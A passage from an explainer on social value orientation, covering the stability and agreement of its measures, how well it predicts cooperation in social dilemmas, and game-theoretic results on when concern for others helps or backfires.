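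Noise also makes people's preferences look less stable than they are. If noise alone keeps the one-week correlation of 0.79 below 1, the underlying preference would have a four-year correlation of about 0.58 / 0.79, or 0.73. The same correction would raise the figures for the personality scales, so it doesn't close the gap between them and SVO. SVO is stable enough to count as a lasting difference between people, but a score from four years ago is a poor substitute for a new one. SVO is also narrower than most traits. Frei and colleagues point out that the Slider Measure doesn't cover related behaviour such as cheating or revenge.

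They also found that people were consistent about whether to consider the other person at all, but less so about how. Answers on the line between the individualistic and competitive points had a correlation of only 0.31 over four years, and answers on the line between the prosocial and altruistic points had one of 0.24. They concluded that the exact form of a person's concern depends more on the situation. A simpler explanation is that almost everyone chooses the same end of these lines. In the Dutch study, people gave the other person an average of 48 to 49 points out of a possible 50 on the individualist–competitor line. When answers vary this little, the correlation can be low even if only a few people change theirs.

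### How often the two main measures agree

*Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* compared the Slider and Triple Dominance Measures in 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions. The Triple Dominance Measure classified 6,672 of them, and the table shows how the Slider Measure classified the same people.

| Slider category | Triple Dominance prosocials | Triple Dominance individualists | Triple Dominance competitors |
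|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| Individualist | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| Competitor | 13 | 13 | 166 |

The two measures agreed on 69.6 per cent of these people. Chance alone would produce about 44 per cent agreement, because both measures put most people in the prosocial category. Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance, was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three smaller studies found agreement of 74 or 75 per cent.

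Neither measure gives perfectly consistent results when repeated, so it isn't fair to expect the two to agree perfectly with each other. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* estimates the maximum agreement to expect at about 80 per cent, but its formula combines a percentage of matching labels with a correlation, so this is only a rough guide.

Most of the disagreements, 62 per cent, were between prosocial and individualist. Different thresholds can explain some of the 647 people whom only the Triple Dominance Measure classified as prosocial, because someone with a weight angle of 20° is a prosocial on that measure and an individualist on the Slider Measure. Thresholds can't explain the 606 people with the opposite result, because no fixed weight angle makes someone an individualist on the Triple Dominance Measure and a prosocial on the Slider Measure. Some of these people may have chosen compromises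 near the middle of the Slider Measure's lines, which the Triple Dominance Measure doesn't offer.

In another 37 per cent of the disagreements, only the Triple Dominance Measure classified the person as a competitor. Competitors made up 13.7 per cent of the people it classified. The Slider Measure classified only 2.7 per cent of all 8,021 people as competitors, and still only 2.9 per cent of those whom both measures classified.

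The size of the problem depends on the country. On the Triple Dominance Measure, competitors made up 3.3 per cent of the Swedish sample, 22.5 per cent of the Argentine one and 31.0 per cent of the South African one. Agreement between the measures ranged from 81 per cent in Switzerland to 48 per cent in South Africa, and was generally lower in countries with more competitors. Some national samples were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but comparing countries by Slider categories is likely to miss real differences in competitiveness.

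### Why the Slider Measure finds so few competitors

Only two of the six Slider items let a competitor answer differently from an individualist. The table gives the angle of each type's ideal answer, followed by the average angles of people grouped by their Triple Dominance label.

| Item | Ideal individualist | Ideal competitor | Prosocials' average | Individualists' average | Competitors' average |
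|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | −45° | 41.7° | 29.8° | −0.9° |
| 2 | 0° | −45° | −1.9° | −2.2° | −13.0° |
| 3 | 45° | 45° | 50.3° | 49.0° | 48.1° |
| 4 | −45° | −45° | 30.7° | −14.4° | −18.4° |
| 5 | 0° | 0° | 33.3° | 13.8° | 13.2° |
| 6 | 0° | 0° | 34.3° | 13.7° | 11.6° |

Competitors can stand out only on items 1 and 2, and the category is so narrow that they must do so on both. But many people labelled competitors didn't answer competitively even on those items. On item 1 their average was close to the middle of the line, although choosing the competitive end wouldn't have reduced their own payoff. The missing options can't explain this. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* suggests that a slider may discourage competitive answers that people would give if they saw them as a separate option, or that the Triple Dominance Measure may encourage such answers by showing a competitive option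 every time.

The paper favours the first explanation because competitors differ from the other groups in trust and social mindfulness. That is weak evidence, since the group's averages could differ even if some of its members were mislabelled. The evidence that competitive options change people's answers is also weak. Individualists had a lower average angle on item 4, which has a competitive option, than on item 5, which doesn't. But the most selfish option is at −45° on item 4 and at 0° on item 5, so someone who always took the most for themselves would show the same drop. The true share of competitors remains uncertain, and researchers who report that share should say which measure they used.

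### Random answers

Careless answers affect the two measures differently. Someone who answers the Triple Dominance Measure at random usually gets no label. The Slider Measure gives everyone a score, and Bakker and Dijkstra found that it classifies the vast majority of random answers as cooperative or individualistic rather than altruistic or competitive.

The positions of the six lines explain why. Scores from random answers centre on the boundary between individualists and prosocials, with a standard deviation of about 12°, so they are about equally likely to fall on either side. The chance that they count as competitive or altruistic is well below 1 per cent. Careless participants therefore look like ordinary ones, so a normal mix of categories doesn't show that people paid attention.

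Besides checking whether preferences are transitive, a researcher should check how far the average allocation is from the centre of the circle at (50, 50). Consistent answers of any type put it at least 40 points away. Someone who marks the middle of every line passes the transitivity check, but their average is only about 33 points from the centre. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues excluded anyone whose average was less than 35 points away, which would exclude this person and roughly three-quarters of those who pick points at random. In their data, 9 per cent of responses failed the transitivity check and 7 per cent failed the distance check, but few failed both, so both checks are worth using.

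A higher cutoff would also remove people with real preferences. With a cutoff of 40 points, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues would have lost 36 per cent of responses, and even a perfectly inequality-averse person would barely pass. Researchers should choose the cutoff before seeing the results and report the findings with and without the excluded people.

### What merging individualists and competitors hides

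Researchers often combine individualists and competitors into a single proself group, partly because they have too few competitors to analyse separately. *Wherefore Art Thou Competitors* shows that this can hide differences between the two. The table uses the Triple Dominance categories.

| Outcome | Prosocials | Individualists | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that left the next person a choice | 68% | 59% | 51% |
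| Lost wallets people in general would return, out of 100 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| Lost wallets people in one's own community would return, out of 100 | 61.3 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| General trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.31 |

Competitors were less socially mindful than individualists and expected fewer people to return a wallet. But the difference between the two groups on the general trust scale was not statistically significant, so the evidence that competitors trust less comes from the wallet questions. Orientation explained only about 5 per cent of the variation between people in social mindfulness and about 1 per cent in each measure of trust.

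The loss is clearest for wallets in one's own community, where combining the two groups gives an average of about 56, 5 below the prosocials. Individualists are only 3 below and competitors are 10 below, so the combined figure describes neither group well. It also depends on the share of competitors in the sample, so two countries could have different proself averages even if individualists gave the same answers in both countries and competitors did too. The distinction also matters for cooperation, because individualists often cooperate with a partner who returns cooperation and competitors usually don't.

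Keeping the Slider Measure's categories separate doesn't solve this problem. Of the people it classified as individualists, about one in five were competitors on the Triple Dominance Measure.

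## How well orientation predicts cooperation between people

People with a more prosocial orientation cooperate more in social dilemmas, but the difference is modest. The correlation between orientation and cooperation is about 0.3 across dozens of experiments, and closer to 0.23 when participants play for real money. Cooperation is more closely related to what people expect others to do, with a correlation of about 0.6.

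### The size of the link

The main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) combined 39 studies with 5,521 people. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in cooperation associated with SVO.

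| Studies | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Balliet and colleagues, all 82 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Participants not paid | 0.39 | 15% |
| Participants paid | 0.23 | 5% |
| Give-some games | 0.29 | 8% |
| Take-some games | 0.22 | 5% |
| Pletzer and colleagues, all 39 | 0.32 | 10% |

The two overall figures are close, but they aren't independent, because Pletzer and colleagues took some of their studies from the earlier meta-analysis.

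Of the factors in the table, payment makes the largest difference to how well SVO predicts cooperation. SVO explains about three times as much of the variation in cooperation when the points are imaginary as when they are worth money. Generosity costs nothing when the points are imaginary, so people who think of themselves as generous can be generous in both the SVO measure and the game. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how people behave when cooperating means giving something up.

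The type of game matters less. SVO predicted behaviour slightly better in give-some games, where each person decides how much of their own money to put into a common pool, than in take-some games, where each person decides how much to take out of one. Balliet and colleagues found no difference between games played once and repeated games. They had expected a stronger link in games played once, since even a selfish player can have reasons to cooperate in a repeated game.

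The overall averages may be slightly too high. In the studies that Pletzer and colleagues collected, the correlation ranges from 0.16 to 0.52, but the four largest studies, with 1,761 people in total, average only 0.25. Journals may be less likely to publish small studies that find no link, which would push the overall average up. Real stakes could also explain part of the difference, because at least two of the four largest studies used them.

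SVO compares well with other ways of predicting cooperation. According to *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), a meta-analysis of personality and prosocial behaviour in games by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) found that SVO had the strongest correlation with decisions in social dilemmas.

### What a correlation of 0.239 means

Murphy and colleagues gave 100 people the Slider Measure and then had them play a single, anonymous prisoner's dilemma, with a lottery deciding who received real money. The correlation between Slider scores and cooperation was 0.239.

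If half of all players cooperated and Slider scores followed a bell curve, this would mean that about 60 per cent of people in the upper half of the scores cooperated, compared with about 40 per cent of those in the lower half. Someone who guessed each player's move from their half of the scores would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If scores have the standard deviation of 14° found in the four-year American panel, cooperators would score about 7° higher than defectors on average. A randomly chosen defector would still have a higher score than a randomly chosen cooperator more than a third of the time.

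With only 100 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.42. A larger study, *The Importance of Reciprocity* (Bartosch and Mischkowski, 2023), found nearly the same correlation, 0.23, between Slider scores and contributions in a game that 521 people played for money, which puts the true figure between about 0.15 and 0.31. Participants had completed the Slider Measure earlier, as part of the laboratory's standard assessment, so a wish to answer consistently within one session can't explain the link.

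These correlations are low partly because a single move is a poor measure of how cooperative someone usually is. In the American panel, choices in a prisoner's dilemma were much less stable than Slider scores, so no measure of a lasting preference could predict them very accurately. SVO is therefore useful for comparing groups, but it is a weak predictor of what one person will do in one game.

### Why expectations matter

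Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel argued in 1977 that cooperation requires both a goal and an expectation. In Pletzer and colleagues' summary, a person must want high joint outcomes and expect the other person to cooperate. A prosocial person who expects the other to defect will defect too, and a selfish person will defect regardless of what they expect.

The prosocial person Pruitt and Kimmel describe is more like someone who wants equal outcomes than someone who gives the other's outcomes a fixed weight. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. Anyone who values a point for the other at more than a third of a point for themselves should therefore cooperate, even with someone who is certain to defect.

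Pletzer and colleagues tested two ways that expectations could affect the link between SVO and cooperation. Prosocials might cooperate more because they expect more cooperation from others. Or they might be the only people whose behaviour depends on what they expect, as Pruitt and Kimmel's claim implies.

Prosocials do expect more cooperation. In 33 studies with 4,793 people, their expectations were 0.4 standard deviations higher than those of individualists and competitors. Psychologists have offered several explanations:

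- The triangle hypothesis holds that competitive people provoke competition, so they rarely see anything else, while prosocials meet both kinds of behaviour.
- The structural assumed similarity bias is a tendency for people of every orientation to assume that others are like themselves.
- The cone model also says that people assume others are like themselves, but that individualists do so most.

The meta-analysis can't show which of these explanations is right, because they differ in the motives they predict people will attribute to others, and the studies measured only how much cooperation people expected. Individualists and competitors both tend to defect, so expecting little cooperation is consistent with attributing either motive.

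Individualists and competitors had almost the same expectations on average, but this comparison is weak because its 13 studies included only 130 competitors, 68 of them from just two studies. The true difference could be as large as a third of a standard deviation in either direction.

### How much of the effect runs through expectations

Pletzer and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which divides a correlation into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't. They started from three average correlations:

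- 0.207 between SVO and expectations
- 0.626 between expectations and cooperation
- 0.317 between SVO and cooperation

Among people with the same SVO, the link between expectations and cooperation is about 0.585, slightly less than the 0.626 found when SVO is not held constant. Multiplying 0.585 by 0.207, the link between SVO and expectations, gives an indirect effect of 0.121. The remaining 0.196 is the direct effect, the link between SVO and cooperation among people with the same expectations. Expectations therefore account for about 38 per cent of the link between SVO and cooperation.

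This calculation assumes that expectations come before the decision to cooperate. But people who have already decided to cooperate may justify it by saying that others will too. Pletzer and colleagues reply that an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the game. This only partly answers the objection, because people can decide before anyone asks what they expect. Pletzer and colleagues also cite experiments in which cooperation rose after researchers changed people's trust. These are better evidence that expectations affect cooperation, but they don't show that the effect is as large as the correlation. If some of the 0.626 comes from justification, expectations explain less than 38 per cent of the link.

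In ten studies that allowed prosocials and proselfs to be compared, proselfs were much more likely to cooperate when they expected cooperation, although Pruitt and Kimmel's claim implies that they should defect either way. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.684 for prosocials and 0.581 for proselfs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Long-term self-interest can't explain most of this result. Five of the ten studies, with 550 of the 692 proselfs, used games that people played only once. The correlation among proselfs in those studies ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. A purely selfish player in such a game should take advantage of a partner who is likely to cooperate. Many people whom SVO measures classify as proself evidently don't do this, although some of them may have projected their own intentions onto their partners.

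### Conditional cooperation in public goods games

Experimenters can spare people from guessing how much others will cooperate by asking what they would do at each possible level of cooperation. Economists usually do this with a public goods game, in which group members choose how much to contribute to a shared pot. In Bartosch and Mischkowski's version, each of four players had €2, and every euro in the pot paid each player 50 cents. A contributor therefore lost 50 cents on each euro contributed, while the other three players gained €1.50 between them.

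Participants first contributed without knowing what the others would give. They then stated how much they would give for each of 21 possible average contributions by the other three, from nothing to the full €2. Researchers call someone a conditional cooperator if they give more as the others give more, and a free-rider if they give nothing in every case.

About 79 per cent of the participants were conditional cooperators and 7 per cent were free-riders. Of the 36 free-riders, 27 were individualists according to the Slider Measure, but 106 of the 157 individualists were conditional cooperators. These 106 had mostly put themselves first when the other person had no decision to make, yet in the game they were willing to give up money to match what others gave.

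Orientation still made a difference. For every extra 10 cents that the others gave on average, prosocials gave about 8 cents more and proselfs about 6. Averaged over all 21 cases, prosocials gave 51 per cent of their money and proselfs 35 per cent. The correlation between Slider scores and this average was 0.32, higher than the 0.23 for the ordinary contribution. Preferences may have been easier to see because people didn't have to guess what others would give. But an average of 21 answers is also less noisy than one answer, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase comes from removing the guesswork.

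Ackermann and Murphy (2019) studied how preferences and beliefs together influence how much people contribute in public goods games. According to Bartosch and Mischkowski, they found that people with higher SVO scores were also more conditionally cooperative. This suggests that SVO partly predicts how strongly someone responds to others, as well as how much they are willing to give. The evidence is mixed, however. Bilancini and colleagues (2022) found the link only when people had to decide under time pressure, and SVO and conditional cooperation were only weakly correlated (0.21) in Bartosch and Mischkowski's data.

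Fixed outcome weights can't produce conditional cooperation in this game. Contributing a euro always costs the contributor 50 cents and gives the others €1.50, so someone with fixed weights would contribute either everything or nothing in all 21 cases. A wish for equal outcomes could produce it, but prosocials who showed more inequality aversion on the Slider Measure's optional items were no more conditional than other prosocials. A stated wish to return others' cooperation had a much stronger link to conditional cooperation, at 0.64. That figure is probably too high, because people described their motive just after filling in the 21 amounts and may have based the description on those answers.

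Ackermann and colleagues suggest that reciprocity can also be understood as a change in a person's SVO when they learn something about the other person. On this view, an individualist who matches a generous group has different preferences towards that group than towards a stranger. A single SVO score can't measure such a change.

In the second of Bartosch and Mischkowski's two studies, with 253 people, those who were more afraid of being exploited tended to make smaller ordinary contributions (r = −0.43). Fear was almost uncorrelated with how strongly people responded to others in the 21 cases, where they no longer risked giving more than they intended relative to the group. Low contributions can therefore come from people who would gladly contribute if they knew others would.

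### Selfish players and tit-for-tat

When a game is repeated, cooperation doesn't require concern for the other player. In 1975, Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello had prosocials, individualists and competitors play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Some always cooperated, some always defected, and some played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

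Individualists cooperated with the tit-for-tat partner, but competitors did not. Individualists mostly took advantage of the partner who always cooperated, whereas prosocials cooperated with that partner too. Individualists therefore cooperated when it benefited them, and their behaviour with the tit-for-tat partner could look just like a prosocial's.

The table shows why cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more. It gives the totals for ten rounds, using the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 rather than those of the experiment.

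| Player's moves | Player's total | Partner's total | Player's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate every time | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Defect every time | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 31 | 27 | 4 |

An individualist who understands the partner's rule does far better by cooperating until at least the ninth round. A competitor has a weaker reason to cooperate, since cooperating never puts them ahead. But defecting every time gives no larger lead than defecting once at the end, because a tit-for-tat partner answers each defection with another. A competitor who knew the rule and which round was last would lose nothing by cooperating until then. Competitors who keep defecting may be trying to win each round, or may not have recognised the rule.

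This result also shows why Pruitt and Kimmel's "goal" must be defined carefully. If it means wanting high joint outcomes, individualists who cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner don't have it, because they want mutual cooperation only because it earns them more. An experimenter who sees two people cooperate for ten rounds therefore can't conclude that either is prosocial.

Surprisingly, Balliet and colleagues did not find a weaker link between SVO and cooperation in repeated games than in one-shot games. Human partners may be less predictable than tit-for-tat, so individualists may often fail to discover that cooperation benefits them. Many experiments also last only a few rounds, which may leave them too little time to learn this.

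### A game with a growing pot

Recent work on the centipede game compares the effect of orientation with the effect of the game itself. Two players take turns choosing whether to take 75 per cent of a pot of money, which leaves 25 per cent for the other and ends the game, or pass and let the pot grow. Passing helps both players if the game continues, but a player who passes may get the smaller share on the next turn.

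In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested two six-turn versions of the game. If nobody took the money, both players got nothing in one version, played by 164 people, and an equal split in the other, played by another 162. Everyone completed the Slider Measure first, then played two rounds with different partners. Standard game theory predicts that selfish players will take the money on the first turn in both versions.

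Most games went past the first turn. In the version that ended with nothing, players most often stopped on the second or third turn. In the version that ended with an equal split, about a quarter of the games reached the end. The share of games that stopped on the first turn fell from 30 per cent in the first round to 15 per cent in the second, perhaps because players who had seen a partner pass expected more cooperation the next time.

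Games also lasted longer when the players were more prosocial. On a scale from 1 (taking the money on the first turn) to 7 (passing every time), the average was 2.92 with no prosocials, 3.20 with one and 3.43 with two. After adjusting for the version of the game, a higher Slider score raised the odds of a later ending by about 25 per cent for the first player and 33 per cent for the second, apparently per standard deviation. The analysis was exploratory, with no prediction set in advance, and answering the Slider Measure just before the game may have strengthened the link.

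How the game ended mattered more than the players' orientation. Adding the game's version to the model improved its Akaike information criterion by about 52 points, and adding both players' Slider scores improved it by a further 8. People who passed at least once had only slightly higher Slider scores than people who never passed, by about 4° in the version that ended with nothing and about 3° in the version that ended with an equal split.

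Some individualists passed in the equal-split version. Saponara and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a fair result nudged them into cooperating, but self-interest could also explain it. Players in this version took the money only about a fifth of the time on each turn, so an individualist who expected their partner to pass could hope for a larger pot later. Passing in this game, like cooperating with tit-for-tat, is weak evidence of concern for the other player.

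Saponara and colleagues also built a model in which strategies spread through a population when they do well. Each player values their own payoff plus a weight, δ, times the other player's payoff. The best-fitting δ was 0.1 for the version of the game that ended with nothing and 0.4 for the version that ended with an equal split, equivalent to weight angles of about 6° and 22°. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, so the groups are unlikely to have differed fourfold in how much they cared about others. The larger δ probably also reflects a wish for equality or a belief that partners would pass. A weight estimated from behaviour in a game can therefore reflect much more than a preference over outcomes.

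### When other people may use AI

Cooperation can also fall when nobody's orientation has changed. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied what happens when people know that others in their group may ask AI for advice. They randomly assigned participants to conditions and compared two of them, each with about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI themselves. Participants in one condition knew that nobody else could use it either, while those in the other knew that some members of their group might.

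Participants played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each token put in the pot paid 0.4 coins to every member, while each token kept paid its owner 1 coin. People contributed an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22 per cent. The evidence for this fall is fairly weak, because the reported averages and standard deviations are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a fall of about 4.4 tokens.

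The share of conditional cooperators was 73 per cent when nobody could use AI and 80 per cent when others might, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people responded less strongly to others' contributions when others might use AI. The experiment did not measure SVO, but the researchers assigned people at random, so the two groups should have had similar orientations on average.

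The possibility of AI changed what people thought others would consider appropriate more than it changed their trust in others to contribute. The contribution they thought others would consider appropriate was 6.61 tokens when AI was a possibility, compared with 8.64 when it wasn't. Their expectations of what others would contribute fell from 7.79 to 7.28 tokens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if people had reduced their own contributions by as much as their expectations fell, this would explain only about a quarter of the fall in contributions. People also felt less close to group members who might use AI, so perceived norms and social distance may have mattered more than expectations of what others would give.

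Expectations changed more clearly in a second game, a weakest-link game. Each person put some of their 20 hours into a joint project, and the smallest contribution in the group determined what everyone earned from it. A selfish player does best by matching the lowest contribution they expect from the others. When others might use AI, the average contribution fell from 12.62 to 10.40 hours, and the contribution people expected from others fell from 11.38 to 9.41. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that people would contribute more, because AI could help the others see that everyone gains from high contributions.

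Uncertainty about what AI would recommend may have been a factor. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. A participant who knew only that others might use AI could not know what advice those people would get or whether they would follow it.

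## What caring about others' outcomes changes in a game

Enough concern for the other player makes cooperation the best move in a prisoner's dilemma. But concern doesn't determine which of several good outcomes players should aim for, and in some games it leaves them worse off than if they were all selfish.

### A prisoner's dilemma at three weight angles

Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Both players have the same weight angle φ, and both know it.

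A player facing a cooperator gains 2 points by defecting, but the other player loses 3, so cooperating is better if tan φ is above 2/3 (a weight angle φ above 33.7°). A player facing a defector loses 1 point by cooperating, but the other player gains 4, so cooperating is better if tan φ is above 1/4 (φ above 14.0°). The table shows what each result is worth to a player at three weight angles.

| Weight angle | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
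|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 3.48 | 0.87 | 4.92 | 1.16 |
| 30° | 4.10 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 1.37 |
| 40° | 4.23 | 3.21 | 3.83 | 1.41 |

At 10° defecting is better whatever the other player does, and at 40° cooperating is always better. At 30° each player prefers to defect against a cooperator (4.33 rather than 4.10) and to cooperate with a defector (2.50 rather than 1.37). This gives two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects, and each player would rather be the defector. If they cannot settle who defects, the remaining equilibrium is for each to cooperate at random 83 per cent of the time, so both cooperate in 69 per cent of games.

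The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with 4 in place of 5, has no middle range, only a single threshold at 18.4°.

The Slider Measure doesn't distinguish between players with weight angles of 30° and 40°, because both score 37.09°. A person at 20° would play like the person at 30° but is classified as an individualist.

In experiments, most people cooperate more when others cooperate more, but players in the middle range do the reverse. Inequality aversion can produce the pattern seen in experiments. Suppose a player values their own payoff minus β times the difference between the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, so the player cooperates if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5β and defecting is worth 1, so the player defects. Two players with β above 0.4 can settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending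 on what each expects the other to do.

### What weights leave unsolved

The stag hunt has the same difficulty even for selfish players. If both hunters hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

Suppose both hunters are at 45°, so that each wants the highest total. The total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. A hunter who expects the other to hunt hare should still hunt hare, because a total of 6 is better than 3. Two people who care about each other as much as themselves can therefore settle on hare, although both would rather they both hunted stag. Giving the other's outcome more weight doesn't help, since a hunter who switches to stag alone loses 3 points and doesn't change the other's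 score.

Concern for the other hunter makes the better outcome easier to reach. A selfish hunter needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag before doing the same. At 45° the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent, because the hunter also counts the 4 points that the other would lose by hunting stag alone.

Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, found that altruism can't eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games, but that one kind of morality can. Their moralists give some weight to what would happen if others acted as they do. In the stag hunt, a moralist who gives this a weight of κ, and their actual payoff a weight of 1 − κ, values hunting stag at 4κ when the other player hunts hare. Hunting hare is still worth 3, so a moralist with κ above 3/4 hunts stag whatever the other player does. Two such moralists always reach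 the better outcome, but one paired with someone who always hunts hare gets nothing.

Two drivers who share a goal can still fail to coordinate at a road junction. Suppose they arrive together. If one goes first and the other yields, the first gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, they crash and each gets −10. At 45°, the drivers have identical aims and no reason to prefer either order, because both orders give a total of 4. Above 45°, each would rather the other went first.

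If the drivers can't agree on who goes first, each may choose at random whether to go or wait. In the random equilibrium, selfish drivers go 21 per cent of the time, crash in 4.6 per cent of encounters and both wait in 62 per cent. Drivers at 45° go 14 per cent of the time, crash in 2.0 per cent and both wait in 73 per cent. They earn an average of 0.29 each, slightly more than the selfish drivers' 0.21, but an agreed order would give them an average of 2.

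*Same Method, Different Task* (2026), a position paper on simulating societies with AI agents, similarly argues that giving agents a shared objective removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem and leaves only coordination. It adds that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". The junction example shows that coordination failures can still do harm.

### How much concern is enough

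Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give a general way to calculate how much players must care about everyone's total payoff for an outcome with the highest total to become a Nash equilibrium. They add α times that total to each player's own payoff and call the smallest α that works the game's selfishness level.

The selfishness level, α, is what a player would gain by changing their move from the best outcome, divided by what the total would lose. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a defector gains 2 and the total falls from 6 to 5, so α is 2. Adding α times the total to a player's payoff gives their own payoff a weight of 1 + α and the other's a weight of α, since the total includes both. Then tan φ is α / (1 + α), or 2/3, which gives the same 33.7° as before.

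The stag hunt and the junction both have a selfishness level of 0, because their best outcomes are already equilibria. The definition requires only that some equilibrium be the best outcome, so a level of 0 doesn't mean players will reach that equilibrium. The selfishness level measures only how tempting it is to leave the best outcome.

In groups, the meaning of "the other's payoff" also matters. For a public goods game in which n players contribute to a pot and the experimenter multiplies it by c, Apt and Schäfer's formula is:

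selfishness level = (1 − c/n) / (c − 1)

In Bartosch and Mischkowski's game, n was 4 and c was 2, so the level was 0.5. Each player must value a euro for any one of the others at a third of a euro for themselves. This corresponds to a weight angle of 18.4° if the angle applies to the sum of the other three payoffs, or 45° if it applies to their average, because contributing a euro costs the player 50 cents and raises the average by 50 cents. Researchers who report an angle for a group need to say whether they used the sum or the average.

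For some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, the selfishness level is infinite, meaning that no weight angle below 45° makes the best outcome an equilibrium. This may matter little in practice, because players can still come close to the best outcome. Suppose two people share a pasture, and each unit of grazing is worth 1 minus the total amount of grazing. When the pair's total payoff is at its highest, a little extra grazing benefits the person who does it and barely reduces the pair's total, so the ratio of that person's gain to the pair's loss has no upper limit. But selfish players still get 89 per cent of the highest possible total, and players who value the other's payoff at half their own get 98 per cent.

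### When altruists make traffic worse

Concern for others can backfire when only some people have it. Suppose 100 drivers are making the same trip. Fifty of them, group A, can take a short road or a detour, and the other fifty, group B, can take the short road or a bypass. Each car on the short road adds 0.2 minutes to everyone's travel time there, so the road takes 10 minutes when 50 cars use it. The detour always takes 19 minutes, and the bypass always takes 10.

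If everyone is selfish, group A takes the short road, group B takes the bypass, and everyone arrives in 10 minutes. Now suppose the drivers in group A value other drivers' time as much as their own. With 50 cars on the short road, each car delays the others by about 10 minutes in total, so a driver in group A counts that trip as about 20 minutes and takes the 19-minute detour instead. As group A leaves, selfish drivers from group B move over from the bypass until the short road again has 50 cars. Group A then takes 19 minutes and group B still takes 10, which raises the average to 14.5 minutes.

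Brown (2020) proved in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can take up to 1.5 times as long on average as selfish drivers alone. The worst case occurs when exactly half the drivers are altruists. On the same kind of road, selfish drivers alone take at most 4/3 of the lowest possible average travel time, a ratio called the price of anarchy. If everyone is an altruist, traffic is optimal.

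These are worst cases, and they depend on the two groups having different routes available. Brown notes that when all drivers can use every road in a set of parallel roads, adding altruists never makes traffic worse. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) also has an encouraging result for games in which each player picks one resource and delays rise linearly. If a share α of the players are altruists, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2α) / (3 − α), which falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1 when all are. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) studies which road layouts guarantee that altruists do no harm.

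### When both players care too much

In some games, two players who both care a lot about each other can push each other to extremes. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, studied games in which two players choose numbers and their costs are quadratic functions of both choices. Each player minimises cos φ times their own cost plus sin φ times the other's. A simple example has these costs:

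player 1's cost = ½(5x² + 4xy + y²) − 6x

player 2's cost = ½(x² + 4xy + 5y²)

Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y. The table shows the equilibrium when both have the same weight angle.

| Weight angle | x | y | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.43 | −0.57 | −4.7 |
| 45° | 1.80 | −1.20 | −5.4 |
| 63.4° | 3.23 | −2.77 | −0.9 |
| 71.0° | 30.19 | −29.81 | 1,619 |

The combined cost is lowest at 45°. Above that, each player's attempt to help the other leads to a larger adjustment in return, and at about 71.6° there is no equilibrium. Calderone and Oishi proved that this kind of breakdown can happen even when both weight angles are between 0° and 90°. They warn that designers who experiment with different levels of cooperation could encounter one by accident. A real machine can't take an infinitely large action, but it could be driven to its limits.

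In this example, two players with the same weight angle reach the breakdown only if they care more about each other than about themselves. If their angles differ, the breakdown can also happen with one player at 45° and the other at about 85°. When both are at 45°, they minimise their combined cost, which has a lowest point whenever each player's own cost curves upwards in every direction.

### Why altruists make weak threats

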